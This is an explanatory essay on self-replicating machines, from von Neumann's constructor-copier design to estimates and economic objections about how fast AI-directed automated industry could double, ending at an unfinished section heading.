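# Self-replicating machines as a means of physical expansion, and what would limit them

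## What a self-replicating machine is, and why forecasts about AI rely on one

A self-replicating machine is one that can build a working copy of itself. Each copy can build further copies, so their number grows exponentially for as long as materials, energy and space last. Living things do this, but nobody has yet built a machine that does it from raw materials without human help. The idea does have a respected theoretical basis, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s, and engineers have studied it ever since, often for use on the Moon. More recently it has become important to people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence. Many of them expect AI systems to speed up AI research, and then expect the effects to spread to mining, building and manufacturing at a pace no human workforce could match, which would require machines that make more machines.

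Most serious proposals are for a self-replicating system, which is a set of machines that can together build another complete set, though no single machine in it needs to copy itself. Von Neumann's argument removed an apparent reason to think that such a system, or a single machine that copies itself, could not exist.

### Von Neumann's problem and his answer

Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution some lines have become more complicated. Machines, however, seem to make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it cuts screws. To build another machine, a machine seems to need a complete description of it and also the equipment to carry the description out, which would make the builder more complicated than what it builds. Each generation of machines that build machines would then be simpler than the last.

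Giving the machine a complete description of itself does not solve the problem, because the tape holding the description is part of the machine, and no finite tape is long enough to describe itself as well as the machinery. Suppose the machinery has 1,000 parts, and each part takes ten pieces of tape to describe (the numbers are only for illustration). Describing the machinery takes 10,000 pieces of tape. Describing those pieces takes another 100,000, describing those takes another million, and so on without end.

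In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the text of a 1948 lecture, von Neumann (1951) based his solution on a result of Alan Turing's. Turing had shown that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if someone gives it a description of that other machine. Turing's machines only write symbols on a tape, but von Neumann wanted machines that build other machines. He imagined one in a reservoir where many loose parts float, and he thought that a dozen or so kinds of part would be enough. His machine has four components.

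- The constructor (A) takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier (B) takes a description and makes a duplicate of it, much as an office machine of the time could punch a fresh paper tape from an old one. What the tape describes makes no difference to the copying.
- The controller (C) switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order.
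- The description, itself assembled from loose parts, says how to build the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not say how to build the description.

Replication starts when the controller activates the constructor, which follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller, with an empty slot for a description. The controller then activates the copier, which duplicates the old description. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine, which is identical to its parent and can replicate in turn. If φ(X) stands for a description of X, then (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) has produced a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, puts the copying before the building, with the same result.

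The regress stops because the machine uses its description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. In the example above, the tape can stay at 10,000 pieces because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history of self-replicators, Taylor and Dorin identify this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. The design also avoids circularity. As von Neumann pointed out, the constructor, copier and controller are fully specified before anyone writes a description of them, and attaching the description doesn't change them.

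Cells turned out to work in much the same way. Von Neumann had compared his description to a gene five years before the discovery of the structure of DNA. In the comparison that Freitas and Merkle report, ribosomes correspond to the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase to the copier, and DNA to the description, which the cell both translates and copies. The match is incomplete because cells contain much that the scheme lacks.

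If the description also covers another machine, F, the system builds F each time it copies itself. F can be anything that the available parts allow. Taylor and Dorin call such a system a "maker-replicator", a general-purpose manufacturer that can also multiply. The ability to build F matters more for industry than for biology. Without it, self-replicating machines would be of little economic interest, because they would produce only copies of themselves.

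### What the proof leaves open

The machine in the reservoir is von Neumann's "kinematic" model, named for the moving, positioning and joining of physical parts. He described it only informally. For a rigorous treatment he turned to a cellular automaton, an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A fixed rule determines each square's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. A "machine" here is a pattern of states, and "building" means putting other squares into the right states. He left this work unfinished when he died in 1957. Taylor and Dorin cite an estimate from the time that one machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the day. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995.

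The detailed mathematics concerns patterns on a grid, and the physical version is a sketch. The only result that carries over to physical machines is the important but narrow logical point that a machine can build its equal without contradiction.

The design depends heavily on the reservoir, which supplies finished parts within the machine's reach. Von Neumann conceded in 1949 that by taking the parts for granted he had set aside half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. He also left out fuel and energy. He expected a random change in the machine or its description to usually be fatal, and Taylor and Dorin note that the design has no means of repairing itself, so damage from outside would easily disable it. A real machine shop spends much of its effort on these problems.

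Von Neumann's constructor is "universal", meaning that it can build any machine that can be assembled from the given kinds of part. Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observes that what counts as universal depends heavily on the setting, and that it takes work to show that a proposed constructor can build itself. He adds that universality is far more than replication requires. A system that could build itself and little else would already replicate. This makes the engineer's task smaller, but someone still has to show, part by part, that each design can build itself.

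### From a single machine to an industry

Once the reservoir is gone, something has to make the parts. An electric motor, for example, needs copper wire, steel, magnets and bearings, and making each of these requires a mine, a smelter or refinery, and machines for shaping the metal. The motor's controller needs computer chips, which come from some of the most complex factories in existence, and all of these plants need electricity. A robot that copied itself from raw materials without outside help would have to contain the equivalent of all this. It makes more sense to keep the mines, power plants and factories as separate, specialised installations and ask whether the whole network can produce a second one. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), from a NASA study of automation in space, similarly proposed an automated lunar factory whose many products would include a duplicate of the factory.

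In one sense such a network already exists. Freitas and Merkle quote the observation that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories, since the present ones must have come from somewhere. American factories buy many of their machines and parts abroad, so the world economy would be a safer example, but the argument shows that a large enough industrial network can make everything it consists of, with many millions of people working in it. Freitas and Merkle count a system that produces all its own structure as self-replicating whether people or computers control it. For the forecasts about AI, however, the reliance on people is the problem, because growth at the speed they describe requires labour to multiply along with the machines, and a human worker takes about two decades to raise and train.

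A system's closure is the share of its needs, in parts, materials, energy and information, that it supplies itself. Freitas and Merkle describe three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can process materials in every way that building a copy requires, energy closure if it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to power the work, and information closure if it can direct and control the work. The NASA study also distinguished between making every kind of part (qualitative closure), making enough of each (quantitative closure), and making them fast enough (throughput closure). A factory that can make ball bearings, but only a tenth of those that a second factory needs, has qualitative but not quantitative closure in bearings.

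A system with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself. Designing one takes repeated passes, because each machine added to make a missing part may itself need parts the system can't make. The NASA team's procedure was to keep adding machines until the system could make every part, and then to make further passes to remove surplus capacity.

When closure is incomplete, the missing parts have to come from outside. Engineers call them vitamins, after the substances that a body needs but can't make. Computer chips are the standard example because they are light, indispensable and very hard to manufacture. Freitas and Merkle report that early studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, though for production lines that were not meant to replicate. At 96 per cent, each tonne of vitamins yields 25 tonnes of finished equipment, which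 greatly reduces the cargo that a system on the Moon would need from Earth. But if only one tonne of vitamins can be delivered each year, the system can add only 25 tonnes a year, however large it has become, so it grows linearly. To grow exponentially, it would need a supply of vitamins that also grows exponentially.

With full closure, or with vitamins in plenty, growth compounds. The usual measure is the doubling time, the time in which a growing stock doubles. A stock that doubles every T years grows in t years by a factor of

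2^(t/T).

A stock of machines that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024 (2^10) in ten years. An ordinary factory that makes one machine a year, none of which helps to build the next, would make ten in the same period. If the stock grows at a continuous rate g a year, the doubling time T is 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The doubling formula holds only while T stays the same and the new machines are used to build more machines. Machines that break down or are put to other uses add nothing to the next doubling. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, works through several such patterns of growth and the problem of closure. Neither the formula nor von Neumann's proof gives the value of T for a real industry, and estimates differ widely; some are about a year and others much longer.

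### Where the machines enter an intelligence explosion

The link with AI goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". He called the outcome of this repeated improvement an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means rapid growth in AI capability that results from AI systems improving AI.

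Good's argument is about design, but a better computer chip has to be manufactured before it can compute anything. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill consider manufacturing as well as design in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and methods. In the chip-technology loop, they take over the research of firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML and design better chips and chipmaking machines. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, with robots mining and transporting the raw materials and building and running the chip factories. The added chips train better AI, which designs better robots.

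The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. "Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room to grow in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print new chips | about 65% | about 6 powers of ten |
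| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | about 80% | about 5 powers of ten, and 9 more with all the energy of the Sun |

The slowest loop can have the best chance of accelerating because the percentages concern the trend, not the starting speed. The trend depends on how much output rises when the inputs double. If output more than doubles, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it exactly doubles, the doubling time stays constant, and if it less than doubles, progress slows. For software, the central estimate that Forethought cites is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could accelerate or slow. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already gives a constant doubling time, and any improvement that the robots make to robot technology pushes towards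 acceleration. Scarcer raw materials would have the opposite effect, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The percentages don't account for regulation or conflict.

Not every intelligence explosion would need such robots. If the software loop were strong enough, AI could advance a long way on existing chips, and Forethought expects software research to be automated first and physical production last. The robots become essential if better software and chip designs alone can't keep progress accelerating, so that further gains require more chips and factories. They are also essential to forecasts of physical output, because software can't replace mines and steelworks. Rapid growth in physical production that results from automated industry building more automated industry is called the industrial explosion.

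In 2004, Freitas and Merkle thought that basic replicators would probably arrive long before artificial intelligence, because replication needs so much less computing. They estimated that describing a replicator would take no more than about 10^12 bits, and often far fewer, while some estimates for human memory ran to 10^15 bits and beyond. That comparison suits the microscopic devices they mainly had in mind better than it suits an industrial network. A network that makes chips and steel depends at every stage on people who notice and fix problems, and nobody has written their skill down as a set of blueprints. Current forecasts therefore place AI before replicators and rely on it to provide the information closure that earlier designs lacked.

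This still leaves the physical work. Doubling the number of robots would double output if robots were the only thing in short supply and could do every job in the chain. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, the robots would depend on labour they couldn't supply, and output could grow only as fast as the workforce grew or robots took over the remaining tenth. Forecasts of an industrial explosion therefore assume, without support from von Neumann's proof, that machines directed by AI could duplicate the entire chain from the mine to the chip factory repeatedly, with hardly any human labour, few parts from outside, and a doubling time of a few years at most.

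## The case that automated industry would double in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that industry run entirely by AI and robots could double in about a year, even if its machines were no better than today's. They published the estimate as a rough research note and warned that they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had used the term "industrial explosion" two months earlier, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had already made the main argument in June 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that a robot industry could eventually double in less than a year, and later in months.

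The estimate assumes cheap and plentiful AI. In a comment on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its two authors wrote that the AI need only match top human experts, and that they had left out regulation and other human obstacles for simplicity. Even so, they expect physical production to lag behind AI, partly because data on physical work is expensive to collect. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, whereas building millions of copies of a perfect robot would take years.

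The proposed expansion has three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and industry begins to replicate itself. Eventually, atomic-scale machines take over manufacturing.

### People as the hands of AI

The first stage needs hardly any new equipment. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they do and advise them in real time. Shulman pointed out that the world already has billions of smartphones, and that even factory workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If the AI did the looking and deciding, people without training could do skilled manual work, including office workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

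Davidson and Hadshar put the gain in physical output at about tenfold, from three factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | In two studies, workers three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 and 1.9 times the mean |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
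| More manual workers | about 2 | People move from cognitive to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which they round to 10, and they think industry could achieve it within a few years. One reader objected that the first factor might be far too low, because it assumes that productivity follows a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, coaching everyone to their level would raise productivity much more.

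There are better reasons to think the total is too high. Some of the lead of the best firms probably comes from having better workers, in which case the first two factors overlap. The third factor fits rich countries, where many people work in offices, better than the world as a whole. The most serious problem is that workers need machines and materials. Ten times as many cars require about ten times as much steel, however skilled the workers are. Shulman, who estimated a similar gain of five to ten times, called that estimate naive because it ignored the delay in building new tools for the workers. Davidson and Hadshar make a small allowance for equipment by using two standard deviations for firms instead of three. Their tenfold increase is therefore best read as what the workforce could produce if equipment and supplies kept up.

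Better coaching brings a one-time gain, so it can't double the workforce again the year after. This stage matters to the rest of the argument mainly because it would supply the labour to build the first large generation of robots.

### From car factories to robots

Shulman proposed that the car industry build that generation. Makers of industrial robots produce a few hundred thousand machines a year and have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. Carmakers produce more than 60 million cars a year and take in more than $2 trillion. American industry converted to military production within several years in the Second World War without AI, and Shulman expected that carmakers could convert to robots similarly. He said their present output, measured by mass, would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year. This checks out, since 60 million cars of about 1.5 tonnes each have the same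 total mass as a billion robots of 90 kilograms.

Mass is a generous measure, however, because high-quality robots cost more per kilogram than cars, as Shulman acknowledged. He thought hands would be the scarcest part. Manufacturers make very few robot hands, partly because nobody has the software to control them well. He expected AI to provide that software and to eliminate most of the wage bill, which pays largely for people's knowledge and skill. If the converted industry then grew tenfold, to about a third the size of the present economy, it would make 10 billion robots a year, and a few billion human workers would no longer matter much for physical tasks.

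From then on, growth would depend on how fast the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves. Davidson and Hadshar picture the kind of network described in the previous section. They expect many of its early robots to be humanoid, because most existing equipment is built for human operators, and later ones to take whatever shape works best. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, so doubling in one year would be a large change. They estimate the doubling time in two ways.

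### How much capital a factory can produce in a year

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare a factory's value with the value it adds each year. Value added is what the factory's products sell for, minus the cost of materials, parts and energy. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion a year in new factories and machines, it can produce its own equivalent in a year. If it adds half as much, it needs two years.

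Davidson and Hadshar apply this to the whole of US manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They print billions, which must be a slip. Their summary table also has the ratio upside down, although their worked example has it right.) The result is

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones in less. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset that. Finally, they think superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They rejected a factor of six, based on the gains to workers and firms in the first stage, as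 too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. These adjustments bring their estimate to a year or less.

Dividing capital by value added overstates the doubling time in one respect, because it assumes that none of the new machines help to build the others. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows continuously at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the formula from the previous section gives a doubling time of 0.69/0.48, or 1.4 years. Wear and tear would lengthen that time.

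A more important condition is that all of the value added goes into new capital, with nothing left to consume. In a reply to readers of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors conceded that the analysis implicitly assumes this. People today consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest about 20 per cent. At that rate, doubling would take five years instead of one, which is growth of about 15 per cent a year rather than 100 per cent. That would still be extraordinary by historical standards.

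The estimate also covers the wrong set of industries. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from firms outside manufacturing, and builders put up the factories themselves. Value added leaves out these purchases by definition, and the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, power plants and railways that supply them. These tend to need a lot of capital for each dollar of value they add. Suppose that manufacturers add 60 cents of each dollar of new capital, using $2.10 of capital per dollar of yearly value added, and that suppliers and builders add the other 40 cents, using $5 per dollar (the 60–40 split and the $5 are invented). The full chain then needs

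0.6 × 2.1 + 0.4 × 5 ≈ 3.3

dollars of capital to produce a dollar of new capital a year, so the unadjusted doubling time is 3.3 years instead of 2.1. Manufacturing also includes food and medicines, and a brewery can't easily switch to making machine tools.

When a reader objected that the estimate neglected raw materials, the same author replied that it includes them implicitly, because value added can take the form of newly mined ore. The author suggested imagining the world's whole stock of capital devoted to mining and building, and asking how long it would take to reproduce itself. That is the right question, but a ratio from US manufacturing can't answer it, because it covers only part of that stock. The calculation needs figures for every industry and for what each buys from the others. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the researcher Damon Binder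 discusses a calculation of this kind, which also gives a doubling time of roughly a year. The omission is therefore a flaw in the argument, but correcting it may not change the conclusion much.

### A robot that pays for itself

The other estimate starts from wages. Shulman reasoned that a robot as good as a top factory worker, working all the time, might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself within months. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation with a more expensive robot. They suppose that humanoid robots suddenly became available that could do every physical task as well as a person, at about the price of present models. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would work three times as many hours, and they assume that AI would make it twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000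 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn enough to buy another robot in five months.

Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar all consider this too simple, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Firms spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If the whole industry has to double in one year, the price of that year's robots has to cover a complete new set of factories, and the charge rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, it rises fivefold.

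The effect depends on how much of the robot's price is a charge for factories and equipment, which Davidson and Hadshar don't specify. Call this share s. With a doubling time of T years, a $100,000 robot really costs

$100,000 × (1 − s + 10s/T),

and it has T years to earn this amount at $240,000 a year. If s is 20 per cent, the two sides balance at a doubling time of about 1.1 years. At 50 per cent the answer is about 1.5 years, and at 100 per cent it is about 2 years. This agrees with the range of one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach more informally. They add that haste is expensive. Building a factory now takes one to two years, and to double in five months the industry would have to build its factories in weeks.

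They then halve the estimate, to about a year or less, by supposing that half the cost of a robot now pays for human cognitive labour, which AI would provide almost free. Shulman expected much larger savings. He thought that mass production, better designs and the replacement of human thinking could cut costs tenfold or more, enough to cancel the tenfold rise in the cost of capital and keep the doubling time under a year. But some of these savings depend on the industry already being very large, so they would help later doublings more than the first.

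The method's weak point is its use of wages. A worker earns $40,000 because workers are scarce relative to the machines and materials they use. Once robots are plentiful, an extra robot adds less because it shares those machines and materials with all the others. Shulman himself warned that a robot's financial and physical returns would diverge, and said that the physical return was what mattered. A robot may earn the price of a second robot in five months even if no one has mined the copper to build it. Davidson and Hadshar also give this estimate less weight than the one from manufacturing.

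Both methods lead to a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement adds little support for either estimate. Before any adjustment they give 25 months and 5 months, and the adjustments that bring them together are mostly guesses in round numbers. The two methods also share some of these guesses, such as the gains from AI management and from working around the clock.

### One year or a few years

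Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of the doubling time. Their main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", but their appendix ends with "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". Over ten years, a stock that doubles every three years grows only about tenfold, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year.

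They give some reasons to favour the faster end. People would help the robots at first, and firms could convert existing factories before they had to build new ones. They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single product can grow quickly by drawing workers, steel and electricity from other industries, as electric cars did, but industry as a whole has no other industries to draw from.

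Another objection is that money can't easily remove some delays. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited averages of 1.8 years for planning and permitting a new mine and 2.6 years for building it, after more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies. The reply was that a three-year delay need not mean a three-year doubling time, because robots could double every year while each three-year round of construction multiplied the number of mines by eight. The arithmetic is correct, but seven mines would then be under construction for every one in operation. Long construction times would therefore reduce growth, even without strictly limiting it, because the resources tied up in unfinished mines would produce nothing until the mines opened.

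### Why later doublings might come faster

A constant doubling time of one year would already transform the economy, but according to the argument, growth would also accelerate. If robots and their factories become twice as cheap to make, the same stock can produce twice as many of them each year, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon this would happen from learning curves, which describe a pattern seen in many industries: the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. They found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures from elsewhere. The right-hand column below converts their figures into the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production.

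| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figure for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't provide its raw data. The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips count doublings of cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so they apply only if research on robots grows at the same rate as the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier and conclude that the stock of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

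Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 years, the next three take 0.75 years, and so on. Thirty doublings then take

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 6 years,

compared with 30 years at a constant rate, and they multiply the stock by about a billion. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the total would be about two years, and if it halved after every five, almost ten. Thirty doublings is also roughly the distance that Davidson and Hadshar consider, since they think that the Earth could power about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far.

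The first nine doublings take 5.25 of the six years, while each of the last three takes only 17 hours. The total therefore depends heavily on the first doubling time. If that were three years instead of one, the same thirty doublings would take 18 years. The end of the calculation shouldn't be taken literally, because a steelworks that copies itself in 17 hours is hard to imagine. Davidson and Hadshar's own extrapolation ends with doubling times of a few days, a few hours or, absurdly, less than a second, depending on the learning curve. They use it only to argue that learning could bring doubling times down to days or weeks, a range they infer from insects and rats and associate with their third stage, nanotechnology. They reason that small objects are faster to build, partly because they have more surface for their volume and can take in materials faster.

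They raise the most important caveat themselves, which is that robots are only one kind of capital, and a type of factory, machine or infrastructure that improved slowly would hold back the rest unless something could replace it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the work in the first doubling goes into things that follow the learning curve above, and 20 per cent into things that never take less work to make. Thirty doublings then take about 11 years instead of 6, and the doubling time can never fall below a fifth of a year, or ten weeks.

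Such a split seems likely, because learning curves depend on cumulative production. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made, so their cumulative production can double many times quickly. Steel, cement and electricity have been produced for more than a century, and the number of humanoid robots could grow a thousandfold without doubling the cumulative production of steel. The learning curve would lower costs in these older industries only slowly at first, though AI research might improve them in other ways.

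Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also argued about whether a superintelligence would learn faster than the historical curves suggest. One thought the curve should become steeper, because a more capable mind needs fewer experiments. The author who replied expected a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, industry might reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but would then continue along the old curve. The author later accepted that human engineers might reach a plateau that a superintelligence could get past. Nobody has data on this, and both positions depend on curves measured only for human engineers.

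Davidson still defends the rapid view. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation from January 2026, he and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times and how natural resources might limit growth. They also discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The first few doublings would matter most for whether it could. A country with a quarter of world output that doubled its output every year, while other countries' output stayed constant, would overtake all of them combined in about 19 months. If it reinvested only a fifth of its output and doubled every five years, it would need about eight years, which would give the others much more time to respond.

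## The case that automated industry would grow much more slowly

The estimates of a one-year doubling time assume that machines can do every job involved in making more machines. Many economists expect some of those jobs to need people for a long time, and think even a few could keep growth slow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI researchers to economists treating such bottlenecks as serious constraints.

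### One task in twenty

Suppose that making a machine takes twenty tasks in fixed proportions, and that 100 people do the work, five on each task. Robots then take over nineteen of the tasks, free of charge and in any quantity. Output doesn't change at all while the same five people do the twentieth task. It rises only when some of the other 95 join them. Once all 100 are doing the last task, output is 20 times what it was, and further robots add nothing. If people must still do a share h of the work, output can grow by a factor of at most

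1/h,

which is 10 if they do a tenth of it and 100 if they do a hundredth.

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Economists describe how easily more of one task makes up for less of another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the proportions are fixed. At 1 or more, no task is essential, and enough of one can raise output without limit. For n equally important tasks, a standard formula for output is

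Y = [(y₁^ρ + … + yₙ^ρ)/n]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, and so on. If σ is between 0 and 1, ρ is negative. A task that robots do in unlimited amounts then contributes nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the result. The table shows how much output rises when robots do nineteen of the twenty tasks in unlimited amounts.

| Elasticity σ | Workers keep their old tasks | All workers move to the last task |
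|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

The middle column follows from a formula that *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies to this case, using 0.3 as its main value. The right-hand column follows from a formula in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models. The twentyfold limit is therefore strict only for fixed proportions, but fixed proportions are a reasonable approximation for machinery, since extra steel can't make up for a missing motor controller.

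Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Progress can also create new weak links. *Bottlenecks* (2024), a study of slow productivity growth in the United States, gives the example of batteries, which become a bottleneck because everything around them has improved faster.

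### Would the last tasks fall in time?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) accepts the arithmetic but thinks it matters little. If people still have to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, and by then someone will probably have found a way to automate the rest. Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the remaining tasks. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months, which would give them about seven years.

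This reply depends on the displaced workers being able to do the remaining tasks and being in the right places to do them. Otherwise the industry is somewhere between the two columns of the table. With fixed proportions, it could run short of the right people long before it grew twentyfold.

It also assumes that the remaining tasks are only a few years harder to automate than the others. That is a strong assumption, because firms usually automate the easy tasks first. Sustained growth would also take more than one further burst of automation. After the first twentyfold increase, output can double again only if the human share of the work halves, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then to 1.25, so an industry that kept doubling every year would have to halve that share every year.

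Past automation was far slower. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. In their scenario based on the computer industry, the share would still take about 17 years to halve at the initial rate. These figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation. They call the measurement "heroic".

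However, Binder assumes an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do, and nothing in the record since 1950 resembles that. If one system could learn almost any task, many tasks would be automated at about the same time, and the 40-year figure would be a poor guide. It would be a much better guide if each of the last tasks needed its own tools, training data and years of testing.

### How long AI would need people

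Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about a closely related question, when AI could become self-sufficient, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems, with the robots, mines, power plants and chip factories they control, could keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

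Lee and Cotra agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. They also agree that AI could run an economy before full self-sufficiency by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He also accepts that once factories are making a good robot in growing numbers, its future cost is fairly predictable. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to keep the world's AI systems running, and Lee doesn't dispute it.

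Cotra and Lee disagree about what the robots lack. Cotra thinks it is mainly intelligence, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and he worries most about wear. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. As an example of slow deployment, he describes Starship's small delivery robots, which needed no great breakthrough and worked well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars could already handle 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee would allow 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion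 that are cheap and easy to repair.

Lee expects firms to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to pay a person to do the rest. By the formula above, that would limit growth to a factor of between 20 and 100. He also doubts that workers could easily move to where they were needed. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of a job, that person has to be in Chile, and there is similar work up telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. When Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could support a large population of AIs and robots, he said no, but he wasn't sure whether it would take millions or hundreds of millions.

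Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the physical tasks at around the same time, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. Those abilities came from one broad course of training, whereas programmers had automated arithmetic and chess separately. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

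Robots alone could meet Cotra's date, but only if they are useful and durable almost from the start and AI systems need no more support than they do now. She mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. By a rough calculation, if that doubled every year, factories would build about 10 million in ten years. Working around the clock, those robots could put in the hours of 30 million people, which is within her guess for the number of people AI needs today. If useful robots are still five years away, annual doubling won't produce enough of them in time.

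### What economists forecast

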